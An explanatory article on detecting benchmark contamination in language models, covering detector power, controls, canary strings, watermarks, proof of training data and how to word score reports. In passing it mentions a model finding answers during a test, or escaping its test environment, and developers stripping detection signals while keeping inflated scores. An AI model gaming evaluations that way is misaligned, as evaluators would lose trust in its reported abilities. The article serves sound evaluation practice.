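| 4 | 0.628 | 0.46 | 24% | 0.731 | 0.87 | 13% |
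| 16 | 0.857 | 1.51 | 7% | 0.943 | 2.24 | 5% |

The loss therefore has an efficacy of about 0.1 after one copy and slightly less than 0.5 after four. The Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained on many trillions would probably memorize the same number of copies less well, which would lower the efficacy.

A better score can raise the efficacy only up to a limit. Let $r(y)$ be the probability of an output $y$ on an exposed item divided by its probability on a clean one. Shihab and colleagues measure the total difference between exposed and clean items by $\rho$, where

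$$\rho^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[(r(y)-1)^2\big]$$

No score computed from these outputs can have an efficacy above $\rho$. They also prove that no test with a 5% false-positive rate can have a power above

$$0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2\rho^2)^m - 1}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5 and 5% of a 500-question test leaked, this comes to 35%, no matter how good the detector is. $\rho$ is zero if exposure does not change the outputs, and adding questions will not help in that case.

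### Where the formula fails

Shihab and colleagues checked the formula on small models whose exposure they controlled. They took 1,400 passages from one source, chose half at random and trained a model on four copies of each. They used the formula to calculate how many passages a test would need to detect a 20% share with 80% power. They repeated this for 12 combinations of model and source. Nine passed their validity checks, one of which required that a classifier given only the text could not separate the two halves.

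In those nine, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 passages. Tests of that size had an actual power of 1% to 74%, clearly below 80% every time. In eight of the nine, the number it gave was only 54% to 86% of the passages the test needed. In the ninth, the score that looked best on the calibration passages did not work on the others.

In similar earlier runs, efficacy had varied fairly little between sets of passages, so the researchers suspect the formula itself. It assumes that average scores follow a bell curve, which is less accurate for small samples, and that the statistical test is less strict than the one they used. They did not separate the two causes.

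The formula was more accurate with a few hundred items. In three runs with deliberately leaked questions, it predicted that the test would need 371 and 301 items where the true number was between 256 and 512, and 208 where it was between 128 and 256. The figures for 500 questions are therefore reasonable rough guides, but the 91% for a 30-question test is probably too high.

For small test sets, Shihab and colleagues replace the formula with simulation. The evaluator takes detector scores for items known to be seen or clean, draws an artificial test set with a chosen share of seen items, and runs the same statistical test as in the real audit. The power is the share of positive results over a few hundred repetitions. They also resample the controls to allow for chance, then confirm the answer on controls they have not yet used.

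In eight of the nine cases, the simulation recommended 30 to 120 passages, which gave a power of 79% to 92%. It made no recommendation in the ninth case, where the formula had prescribed 22 passages, which gave a power of 1%.

### When the detector flags nothing

Some detectors, such as completion tests, judge each question separately. Suppose that such a detector flags an exposed question with probability $s$ and never flags a clean one. A question chosen at random then has a probability of $\alpha s$ of being flagged, and the chance of no flags among $m$ questions is $(1-\alpha s)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the exposed share:

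$$\alpha_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{ms}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If the detector flags none of the 500 problems and $s$ is 0.5, the limit is 1.2%, or six problems. If $s$ is 0.01, the limit is 60%, or 300 problems. When $s$ is below 0.006, the limit exceeds 100% and the result rules nothing out.

Both values of $s$ are realistic. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, which implies an $s$ of around 0.5 or higher, even if the model had trained on every problem. OLMo 2 32B completed only 0.74% of the 50-token endings that Cooper and colleagues took from its training data.

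The limit still holds if the detector occasionally flags clean questions, because false positives only make zero flags less likely. But an evaluator who gets one flag can't dismiss it as a false positive and still use the formula for zero flags. With one flag, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the limit for $s = 0.5$ rises from 1.2% to 1.9%.

The exposed share $\alpha$ is the $q$ in the earlier formula for an inflated score, $A + qg + (1-q)h$. If $\alpha$ is at most 1.2%, exposed questions can have added at most 1.2 points to the score. This bound does not limit $h$, the gain on questions the model did not see.

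### How far a negative changes the odds

The probability that a model was exposed also depends on what the evaluator believed before running the detector. Suppose a benchmark has been online for years, and dates and corpus searches make an evaluator 70% sure that a model trained on it. The detector gives a positive result for 60% of exposed models (its sensitivity) and 5% of unexposed models (its false-positive rate).

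Among 1,000 models in this position, 700 would be exposed, and 280 of those would test negative. Of the 300 clean models, 285 would test negative. Exposed models would therefore account for 280 of the 565 negatives, or about 50%. With a sensitivity of 10%, they would account for 630 of 915, or 69%, which is almost the same as the 70% exposed before testing.

This is Bayes' rule. For a prior probability $\pi$, a sensitivity $d$ and a false-positive rate $f$,

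$$P(\text{exposed} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

| Sensitivity | Probability of exposure after a negative | Probability of exposure after a positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 82% |
| 30% | 63% | 93% |
| 60% | 50% | 97% |
| 95% | 11% | 98% |

A negative result is weak evidence unless the detector has high sensitivity, though a positive is informative even from a weak detector if the false-positive rate really is 5%. The prior also matters. An evaluator who began only 20% sure of exposure would be about 10% sure after a negative from the detector with 60% sensitivity.

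Sensitivity is the test's power, so it depends on what share of the problems the evaluator suspects leaked. With 500 problems and an efficacy of 0.5, it is 80% if 22% of the problems leaked, about 30% if 10% leaked and 14% if 5% leaked. A negative result should therefore lower an evaluator's confidence in a suspected leak from 70% to 33% if the suspected share is 22%, but only to 63% if it is 10%.

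Low sensitivity is common in practice. When Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference on two medical exams, it detected four of 14 known exposures, a sensitivity of 29%. Evaluators can't assume the same sensitivity in another audit, because the study's three methods performed very differently depending on the model and the data.

### Building controls by further training

To estimate $e$, $s$ or the sensitivity, an evaluator needs both clean controls and seen controls. Clean controls can be questions written after the model's release. Seen controls are harder to find when the training data is undisclosed. Old Wikipedia articles were almost certainly in the data, but they probably appeared many times, so a detector would look more sensitive on them than it is on a test question that appeared once or twice.

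Because anyone can continue training an open-weight model, an evaluator can create seen controls:

1. Collect new questions of the same kind as the benchmark and divide them at random into two halves.
2. Train a copy of the model on ordinary text with one half mixed in, using a plausible number of copies.
3. Train a second copy on the ordinary text alone.
4. Run the detector on both halves with both copies of the model. Subtract any difference that the second copy also shows.
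5. Use the resulting scores to simulate tests with known shares of exposed questions, and count how often the detector finds them.

Comparing the model with its second copy helps catch false signals. In one experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on the answers to a set of reading questions, without the questions. The detector appeared to separate these items from held-out ones, with an efficacy of 0.19. But a copy trained only on ordinary text showed the same difference, so the detector had found no evidence of training on the answers.

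A developer can create better controls for seen questions by planting test questions during the original training run, as Wei and colleagues propose. They found that about ten planted questions were enough to fit the two numbers needed to convert a detector's raw score into a usable probability of exposure.

The calibration transferred fairly well between datasets. In simulated MMLU tests with heavily repeated questions, the uncorrected score had a typical error of 13.1 points. Correcting it with a detector calibrated on MMLU questions reduced the error to 4.7 points, and calibrating on Wikipedia passages instead reduced it to 5.5. But with 16 copies per question, the Wikipedia calibration slightly increased the error, from 6.4 points to 6.9.

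### Why the estimates may not transfer

Controls added by further training are the last data the model is trained on, while a real leak may have happened trillions of tokens earlier. The Hubble experiments showed that the effects of early exposure can fade completely, so a detector that easily finds the new controls may miss an old leak.

The difference is even greater if the evaluator fine-tunes on a small set of controls. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, notes that membership inference works much better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data, because fine-tuning sets are small and models often train on them several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation. Mixing the controls into a large amount of ordinary text reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

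The form of the leak matters too. When Shihab and colleagues compared four forms on their small model, they found these differences between exposed and held-out items, measured like an efficacy and averaged over five runs:

| Form of the leaked item | Difference | Smallest detectable share of 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 11% |
| Paraphrased question | 0.70 | 16% |
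| Words in shuffled order | 0.44 | 25% |
| Answer only | −0.01 | None |

The last column applies the formula for $\alpha_{\min}$. Each item appeared four times during a short final stretch of training, so the shares in that column would probably be higher for a leak from earlier in training. The comparison between forms is also imperfect, because the researchers could validate paraphrases for only 138 of the 200 items. Even so, controls made from exact copies would clearly overstate how well the detector finds other forms.

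Continuing to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is also expensive, so an evaluator may have to build the controls on a smaller related model. Braun warns that memorisation grows with model size, and that results from a 410-million-parameter model will not carry over to one with 70 billion parameters. The smaller model will usually remember less, so controls built on it could make the detector look weaker than it is.

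Post-training adds a further difference, because controls added to a finished model have not gone through it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that this later training can weaken the signals that detectors use while the score stays inflated. The value of $s$ for a base model may also be far too high for models derived from it. Anand found that a model distilled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed only 2.6% of MATH-500 problems.

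Leaked questions can also change how a model scores clean ones, although Shihab and colleagues' calculation assumes they do not. If training on leaked problems also makes the model more confident about new problems in the same style, the gap between suspect and clean items shrinks, and the detector has less power to find a leak with this broader effect.

When an evaluator builds controls on the audited model, most of these differences make a detector look more sensitive than it is. Such controls are therefore more reliable for showing that a detector is inadequate than for showing that it works. If a detector can't find exact copies that the model was just trained on, its failure to find the same number of older or reworded copies is very little evidence that they are absent.

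### Several negatives

Several weak negatives are stronger evidence than one only if the detectors don't always make the same errors. If three detectors each have a sensitivity of 60% and their errors are independent, all three will miss an exposed model only 6.4% of the time. Three negatives would then reduce a 70% probability of exposure to about 15%. But if the detectors always agree, the first negative reduces the probability to 50% and the other two add nothing.

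Many detectors are closer to the second case because they use the same information. Loss and Min-K%, for instance, use the same token probabilities, and in the Hubble results for MMLU their AUCs differed by at most 0.003 at every number of copies. Equal AUCs don't prove that two methods miss the same items, but methods that share so much input probably miss many of the same ones. Zarzecki and colleagues also used the same set of such scores for both dataset inference and its post-hoc version.

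Detectors that use different outputs can still fail for the same reason. A completion test and the order test work differently, but both can miss a benchmark that reached the training data only as paraphrases. If the model has forgotten the questions, exposure is hard to detect by any method. A second negative result is stronger evidence if its detector can find forms of exposure that the first would miss.

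An evaluator can measure how much a group of detectors adds by running all of them on the same simulated tests and counting how often they all miss the leakage. This count reflects any overlap in what they miss, so the evaluator doesn't need to assume the detectors are independent.

More detectors also mean more chances of a false positive. With five independent detectors at a 5% false-positive rate each, a clean model has a 23% chance of at least one positive. The evaluator can lower each detector's rate to 1%, which brings the combined chance down to about 5% but reduces each detector's power. Either way, the evaluator should fix the list of detectors and the rule for combining them before seeing any results, because otherwise it is too easy to report only the negatives.

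### What a negative can establish

Suppose an evaluator builds controls for the 500-problem test on the audited model itself, using four exact copies of each problem. In simulations where 22% of the test problems have this kind of exposure, the detector finds it 80% of the time. If the detector finds nothing on the real test, the evaluator can say that such exposure to much more than 22% of the test is unlikely.

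A negative result rules out only the forms of leak and amounts of exposure that the detector has caught under similar conditions. Braun recommends always publishing the detection limit with a negative result, because readers otherwise can't judge how strong it is. The evaluator should also state how many copies of the controls went into training and at what stage.

A negative result doesn't show that the test was absent from the training data. A leak of 20 problems would probably have gone unnoticed. The result also doesn't cover paraphrases, translations or answer keys unless the evaluator has tested the detector on them separately. Braun points out that a developer could deliberately remove the signal a detector relies on and keep most of the score gain.

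A negative result doesn't show that the score is free of inflation either. If only a small share of the test questions was exposed, the direct gain from them is limited, but the model may have trained on reworded questions that also helped with the rest of the test. In the MuSR experiments, scores on the unduplicated questions rose ten points. A detector that correctly reported those questions as unseen would not have revealed the rise.

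A lower limit of zero on exposure is also not evidence that a model is clean, because it is compatible with any amount of exposure. Besides their main test, Shihab and colleagues developed a certificate, which is a 95% confidence lower limit on the exposed share. With 512 items, the certificate was zero in all six settings they tried. They estimate that certifying a share of 10% to 20% would have required between about 3,500 and 79,000 suspect items and as many controls.

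### The case for relying on a negative

Weak detectors mostly miss light exposure to test questions, which may not affect scores much. In Wei and colleagues' simulated MMLU tests, 30% of the questions had leaked. The table shows the typical error in the uncorrected score and how well Min-K%++ separated leaked questions from clean ones.

| Copies of each leaked question | AUC of Min-K%++ | Typical error in the score |
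|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 points |
| 16 | 0.79 | 6.4 points |
| 64 or 256 | 1.00 | 13.1 points |

The leaks that distorted the score most were also the easiest to detect. If this holds generally, an evaluator who wants to know whether leakage explains a 15-point lead only needs a method that reliably finds heavy repetition, even if it misses single copies. A negative result from that method would be good evidence that the lead has some other cause.

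Score inflation can be small even when a negative result doesn't rule out leakage of a large share of the test. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, four copies of each question in the training data raised a 1.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those questions by about 15 points. If a negative result limits such exposure to 22% of the test, the likely inflation of the overall score is around 3 points. That would be enough to change the order of two models with similar scores, but not to explain a large gap.

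Braun also argues that a careful negative result with a stated detection limit is more useful than another detector with a high AUC on a flawed dataset. Other researchers can check the limit, improve on it and decide whether it is low enough for their purpose.

This case is strongest for base models and exact copies, which Wei and colleagues studied. Their models had no post-training, which can restore the effect on scores of exposure that seems harmless in a base model. When the leaked questions are reworded, how easily the leak can be detected can also be a poor guide to how much it inflates scores. A negative result from a well-powered test on a base model is therefore good evidence against heavy verbatim leakage in pretraining. The same result is much weaker evidence for a chat model whose post-training data is undisclosed, unless the evaluator has shown that the detector still works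 after similar post-training.

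## Evidence stronger than a detector, and reporting a score without it

An evaluator working from a finished model usually has to guess how a detector would score questions the model had trained on. Benchmark authors and model developers can supply better evidence, but authors have to prepare it before publishing the test, and developers before or during training.

### What a benchmark's author can do

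#### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that the author puts in every file of a benchmark, usually beside a request not to train on it. Developers can search their data for the code and drop any document that contains it. Evaluators can test whether a finished model reproduces the code by supplying all but the last eight characters. If each missing character is one of 16 possible digits and letters, a model that was not trained on the code has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of completing it correctly.

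A model may not have memorized the code well enough to write it out but still assign it a higher probability than other codes. The evaluator can generate 999 decoys the same way as the real code and compare the model's loss on all 1,000. If the real code has the lowest loss, the p-value is 0.001, by the same reasoning as in the order test.

A positive result shows that the model trained on a page containing the code, which might have been the test file or just somebody's list of canary strings to filter out. A negative result proves very little, because the forum thread about the tank problem doesn't include the code. A developer who removes every marked document will still train on the thread, and the model will learn the problem without learning the canary.

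#### Watermarks

A watermark is harder to separate from the questions because it is in their wording. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, describe a scheme that makes randomly chosen pairs of words appear together unusually often. It works as follows:

1. The author lists fairly common words in the benchmark (those ranked 50th to 500th by the number of questions they appear in) and draws 250 pairs of them at random. These pairs are the secret key.
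2. A language model edits the questions. If the key pairs "tank" with "initially", for example, it might change the tank problem to begin "A tank initially holds 240 litres".
3. The author publishes the edited questions and keeps the key.
4. An evaluator later asks the suspect model 20,000 times to "generate a QA question", without showing it any of the benchmark.
5. For every possible pair, the evaluator measures how strongly the two words go together in the model's output. If the correlation is at least 0.03 higher than in the original, unedited benchmark, the pair counts as raised.

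The model will raise some pairs by chance or because of its writing habits, so the question is whether the key contains more of them than a random key would. Suppose the author drew two of ten possible pairs as the key. If the model raises only those two, the p-value is 1/45, because the author could have drawn 45 different keys and only one matches.

In general, if $K$ of $N$ possible pairs are raised, and $x$ of them are among the $d$ pairs in the key, the p-value is the share of all possible keys that would contain at least $x$ raised pairs:

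$$p = \sum_{z=x}^{\min(d,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{z}\binom{N-K}{d-z}}{\binom{N}{d}}$$

If 2,000 of 100,000 possible pairs are raised, a key of 250 pairs would contain five raised pairs on average. If it contains 12, the p-value is about 0.005.

This p-value is valid without any assumption about the model. The model's output is fixed before the calculation, so the only random element is the author's draw of the key. If a model has had no contact with the edited questions, even indirectly, its output can't depend on which key the author drew, however odd its style. The guarantee requires a truly random draw and a threshold that nobody has adjusted after seeing the key. An author can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the key with the benchmark so others can later confirm that the key hasn't changed.

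Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on watermarked questions from MMLU and two science tests. They detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% significance level. They then mixed 1,000 watermarked science questions with growing numbers of research abstracts. The table gives the median p-value over five keys.

| Model | Watermarked questions only | 3.3% of the training text | 1.6% | 0.7% |
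|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Below 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Below 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

A median of 0.048 means that the test would miss the watermark for nearly half of the keys. So at 0.7%, the method is reliable for at most one of the four models, even though all four were trained on every question three times. Real leaks can be much smaller. All of QA-base, the collection that contained the reworded GPQA questions, made up about 0.05% of the data in its stage of Soofi S's training.

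If a larger model shows no trace of the watermark, its developer probably did not fine-tune it on a small dataset dominated by the edited questions. The lack of a trace is weak evidence about pretraining, which the researchers did not test. The watermark survived random word deletions and synonym substitutions fairly well, but the researchers acknowledge that thorough rewriting can erase it.

Watermarking also changes the test questions. A language model compared the original and watermarked MMLU questions and classified 96% as having the same answer. Some of the other 4% may be the model's errors, but the benchmark's author would have to check them by hand. Nobody can watermark a benchmark that is already public.

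For open-weight models, evaluators can also use watermarks that show up in token probabilities. On MMLU, one such method produced a far lower p-value than the word-pair scheme for Llama 3 8B, but its result for Llama 3.2 3B was not significant, while the word-pair scheme's was.

#### Reserved questions

An author can also publish a random selection of the questions and keep the rest private, as in the dataset inference example. Because the selection is random, an evaluator can compute a p-value by repeatedly shuffling the "published" and "reserved" labels and counting how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

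Unlike a canary or a watermark, reserved questions can also put an upper bound on how much leakage inflated a score. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 published questions right and 79% of 500 reserved ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 6 points, so having seen the published questions probably added no more than 6 points to the score. This bound doesn't include gains from skills the model learned from leaked questions that also help on the reserved ones, as in the MuSR experiments.

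The reserve has to be large, though. With 50 reserved questions instead of 500, the interval would be more than twice as wide.

A benchmark author can hold back alternative wordings of questions instead of whole questions. The STAMP method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published wording than to the private ones. Huang and colleagues found that STAMP could flag uncontaminated models more often than its stated error rate, so the choice of statistical test matters as well as the random choice of which wording to publish.

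#### Releasing questions without their text

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes publishing a model's internal representation of each question instead of its text. When a model processes a question, it computes lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and stores them to use when generating the answer. Benchmark authors would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish these stored numbers, one more internal state for the last token, and the correct answer in plain text. Evaluators would convert the numbers into a form that suits the model under test, which could then answer the question without receiving its text.

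The files would be manageable, as the ICML 2026 poster for *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* puts MMLU at about 3.7 gigabytes after compression. The conversion between models is the weakest part of the plan. It relies on evidence that different models represent text in similar ways, but the proposal doesn't include a working benchmark. If a model scored badly, an evaluator could not easily tell whether the model lacked ability or the conversion was poor.

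The text may not stay hidden either. In the first layer of a standard model, a token's key depends only on the token and its position, so anyone with the anchor model's weights could compute the key for every token in its vocabulary and look for a match. The proposal's suggested defences include adding noise and withholding the anchor model's weights, but noise could make the test less accurate, and secret weights would leave evaluators dependent on whoever holds them.

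The proposal also assumes that developers can't fine-tune on the stored numbers because training needs the full text. But a model has to compute its answer from those numbers during the test, so a developer could run the same computation in training and adjust the weights towards the published answer.

A hidden release would still keep questions out of ordinary web crawls, but it contains no mark to look for later. A model's failure to reproduce one is therefore not evidence that it never trained on the test. Whether it did depends on whether anyone has recovered the text or trained on the stored numbers.

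### What a developer can show

#### Published data

Published training data is the best evidence of exposure, since one matching document is enough to establish it. Anyone can check for a match, for instance by submitting a benchmark to Infini-gram mini, which searches public corpora.

Published data is weaker evidence that a test is absent, because the search covers only what the developer listed. A developer could leave out a file, deliberately or by accident, and the list would look the same. Even the published totals for Soofi S, one of the best-documented models available, could not reveal a missing file. The sources for its first stage of training add up to about 23 trillion tokens, of which the run used about 20 trillion. The source counts are approximate because Droste and colleagues took them from dataset descriptions that count tokens in different ways. The 3-trillion-token gap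 is more than 900 times the size of QA-base.

They estimate that outsiders can rebuild about 99% of the training mixture. The exception is a licensed archive of 193 million German newspaper articles, whose text they can't redistribute, so nobody outside the project could confirm that a reading test based on German news is absent from the data.

#### Inspection

A developer that can't publish its data could let a trusted inspector search it in private. The inspector could bring unpublished questions, look for paraphrases as well as exact copies, and report only the number of matches. This would protect trade secrets and licensed text, but as with published data, there would be no proof that the model trained on the files provided and no others.

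#### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses that weakness. It defines a proof of training data as a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The developer hands over a training transcript containing the data in the order used, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier then runs several checks.

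The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next stretch of training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two should be close but won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original.

A cheaper check relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues measure memorisation as

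$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

In experiments on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, memorisation of each batch of text peaked, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. If a developer invents a checkpoint or skips much of the listed data, the peak will be missing or too weak. The verifier needs only a small sample of each batch, so it can check every stretch of training.

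A dishonest developer might also construct a different dataset that leads to the same final weights. This is harder if the developer commits before training to a random seed (a number from which the computer generates its random choices) that fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. The least demanding checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

These methods are much better at catching a largely false dataset than a small omission. Choi and colleagues write that any efficient check is nearly certain to miss a dataset that differs from the true one in only a few places, and leaving out a leaked test is that kind of difference. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints, and the verifier repeats ten chosen at random. If an unlisted test file went into one stretch, the verifier has a 1% chance of choosing it. If copies went into ten stretches,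 the chance of choosing at least one is about 10%. Even if the verifier repeats an affected stretch, a few hundred questions among billions of tokens may change the weights less than hardware noise does.

The memorisation check doesn't fill this gap, because it tests whether the model trained on the listed data, and a leaked test set would be missing from the list. The verifier could also measure memorisation of the benchmark itself at every checkpoint, which should reveal more than testing only the finished model. But this again depends on a detector and its limited statistical power.

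#### The EU's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. NVIDIA has published one for its Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL models, which process images and video as well as text. The summary lists ten languages in the training data and gives the amount of video as between 10,000 and 1 billion hours. It gives the latest date of data collection only as "2025".

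A summary this broad can't settle whether one test question was in the training data. If the date covers every stage of training, it might help with a test published in 2026, but it leaves the question open for one published in March 2025. A summary could also establish that exposure was likely by naming a dataset known to contain the test. If it doesn't name such a dataset, that proves nothing, because the leaked questions might have come from a forum page or a collection with another name.

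### The cost of being open

The Soofi S team learned about its leak from people examining the published QA-base files. The Decoder reported the model's release on 13 July 2026, and by 24 July the consortium had published a corrected report.

The developers then audited the rest of QA-base and found mislabelled test files from three benchmarks besides GPQA: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They had not reported scores on any of these, but disclosed the problem so that nobody would misread later results. They removed GPQA from the averages of all 16 models in their comparison, released a cleaned dataset and stopped selecting data by label alone.

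They also promised to run a word-overlap filter on future training mixtures. Such filters miss most paraphrases, so the protection will have to come mainly from the new rules for selecting data.

The consortium lost a headline result and had to publish an apology. QA-base was a public download, so another developer may have trained on the same file and released only the weights, and may still be advertising its model's GPQA score. A reader comparing the two models would see a documented contamination incident only for the consortium's, although the other might be just as contaminated.

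The same goes for Olmo 3. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* could report duplicates of benchmark questions in Olmo 3's training data only because the developers had published the data. Reported leaks therefore depend on how closely people can inspect the training data as well as on how much leaked, so counting known incidents is a poor way to compare open-data models with others. Godey and colleagues argue that the current state of the field gives developers a strategic incentive to contaminate their models, whether actively or by neglect.

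Nicolas Flores-Herr, a project participant, told The Decoder that the incident shows the open approach working. This is fair, although openness helped only after the scores had been published. The consortium also points to a separate evaluation on withheld questions, which confirmed its results. This evidence is useful, but Ellamind, the company that ran the evaluation, belongs to the consortium.

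Readers can reduce the disadvantage of disclosing training data by treating undisclosed data as unknown rather than assuming it is free of test questions. In a GPQA comparison, Soofi S should have no score, and a model with undisclosed data should have its score marked "exposure possible".

### A form that accepts "unknown"

Angulo and colleagues turned this idea into a disclosure form in August 2026. Whoever publishes a score fills in four fields:

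- results for subgroups of the test, such as rare and common diseases
- how the evaluator ran the model, including the software, the computing budget and the number of attempts
- what the evaluator did about each of five kinds of contamination
- whether anyone can generate fresh questions by the same procedure

The five kinds of leakage are direct (the test items leaked), derivative (the items' source material leaked), temporal (the model trained on data from after the event it is supposed to predict), distributional (the pattern of the questions is too familiar) and acquired (the model found the answers during the test). For each kind, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".

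An evaluator who enters "unknown" should give one of three reasons. "Unverifiable" means the evaluator has no way to find out, as is usual when the training data is undisclosed. "Not assessed" means the evaluator could have checked but didn't, and "withheld" means the answer is known but confidential. For an open-weight model, evaluators will often have to enter "unknown" for direct contamination, but rarely for acquired contamination, because they control the computer that runs the test.

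Angulo and colleagues also surveyed current practice. Two outside coders read 41 documents: 12 system cards (developers' reports on their models), 20 benchmark papers and nine third-party evaluations. They recorded whether each document gave the information fully, partly or not at all for its first capability score. The rates in the table come from the 38 documents left after exclusions. Kappa measures how much the coders agreed beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

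| Information about the score | Fully reported | Fully or partly reported | Same code from both coders | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for subgroups | 39% | 58% | 45% | 0.18 |
| How the model was run | 13% | 92% | 48% | 0.10 |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
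| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |
| Generating new questions | 11% | 50% | 59% | 0.35 |

No document covered all five kinds of contamination. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the coders agreed poorly and one of the paper's own authors settled the disputed entries. The two zeros for kappa are weaker evidence of disagreement than they appear, because both coders found almost nothing on those subjects and so would often have agreed by chance. Agreement on subgroups and acquired contamination was poor even after the researchers allowed for this. Many of the disputes over acquired contamination were about whether it could apply to the evaluation.

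People filling in the form would face fewer of these difficulties, since they know how they ran the test, but the researchers have not yet studied how well authors complete it. One of the researchers' own examples wrongly marks acquired contamination as "controlled" because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. Under the form's rules, the entry should be "unknown" because nobody had monitored whether the model escaped its test environment.

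The form can't verify the precautions it records, but it makes a missing precaution easy to notice. An evaluator who has tested a model for leakage also needs to report the detection limit and the results on new questions.

### A sample statement

The statement below does this for an invented model, Corvid-32B-Chat, on the university group's 500 problems. Its figures are also invented, except for the detection limit, which comes from the calculation in the previous section.

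> Corvid-32B-Chat answered 84% of the benchmark's 500 problems correctly. The evaluators ran the weights released on 12 September 2026 on their own computers, without tools or network access, and gave the model one attempt at each problem at temperature 0. The problems and answers went online on 15 January 2026. The developer says the model's pretraining data ends in November 2025 but gives no date for its post-training data, and its account of decontamination does not mention this benchmark. A search of public web crawls from before the model's release found 212 of the problems word for word. The model may have been trained on some of the problems, but nobody outside the company can inspect the data to find out how many. A test based on token probabilities found no sign of exposure in the base model. In simulations with four exact copies of each leaked problem, this test detected a leak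 of 22% of the problems 80% of the time. The evaluators did not measure its power to detect smaller leaks, paraphrases, translations or leaks in post-training. In October 2026 the benchmark's creators wrote 500 new problems by the same procedure, and Corvid answered 79% of them correctly (95% interval 75% to 83%). Wren-30B, a model released before the original problems, scored 71% on the old set and 69% on the new one. Corvid's drop was 3 points larger than Wren's (95% interval −4 to 10 points). The evidence supports the claim that Corvid-32B-Chat answers about 79% of new problems of this kind correctly when run in this way. It does not show that the model's training data was free of leaked problems, or that the model would do as well on other kinds of mathematics.

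The final claim uses the score on the new problems and leaves out the old score of 84%. The interval for the excess drop includes both zero and 10 points, so the evaluators can't tell whether leakage inflated the old score. They don't need to know, because the new problems directly measure what most readers care about.

If the evaluators had not tested the model on new problems, the last paragraph would have to claim much less: "Corvid-32B-Chat answered 84% of these published problems correctly. The evaluators cannot say how much of this score is due to leakage, and do not offer it as an estimate of the model's score on new problems." Based on the negative detector result, they could add only that heavy verbatim leakage in pretraining is unlikely.

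### Wording for different decisions

The same results need different wording depending on what readers will do with them, because an inflated score can cause different mistakes.

A ranking depends on the differences between models. Suppose another model, Heron-34B, scores 82% on the old problems and 80% on the new ones. Corvid scores higher on the old set but lower on the new one, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in Heron's favour to 4 in Corvid's. A fair entry would read, "Corvid and Heron are tied. Either may have trained on the original problems, so the ranking uses only the new ones." A leaderboard that ranked them by their old scores would be ranking them partly by an unknown amount of leakage.

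A buyer cares less about how models rank than about how often the model will be right on the buyer's own work. The statement could read: "We expect the model to answer about four in five new word problems of this kind correctly. Buyers who want to rely on it for other work should first test it on examples of that work that have never been public." A water company could try the model on 200 old calculations from its own files. If the model got 150 right, the company could expect it to be right roughly 69% to 81% of the time on similar work. This estimate would be more useful to the company than any correction to the public score.

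A report should word its doubts about leakage differently when a high score is bad news. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and a score above a set threshold triggers extra safeguards. Leakage can push a model over the threshold when its real ability is below it, but wrongly dismissing a high score is more dangerous than applying unnecessary safeguards. If the threshold is 60% and the model scores 64%, the report should say: "The model has reached the threshold. Leakage may have contributed, but the safeguards apply unless results on new tasks show that its ability is below the threshold."

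Leakage usually raises scores, so it is less likely to make a score below the level misleading. The bigger risk is that the evaluator gave the model too little time, too few attempts or poor tools. Angulo and colleagues point out that, unless the evaluator reports the effort made, a claim that a model can't do something describes only the test set-up. For an open-weight model, the report should also state that the result applies to the weights as released, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further.

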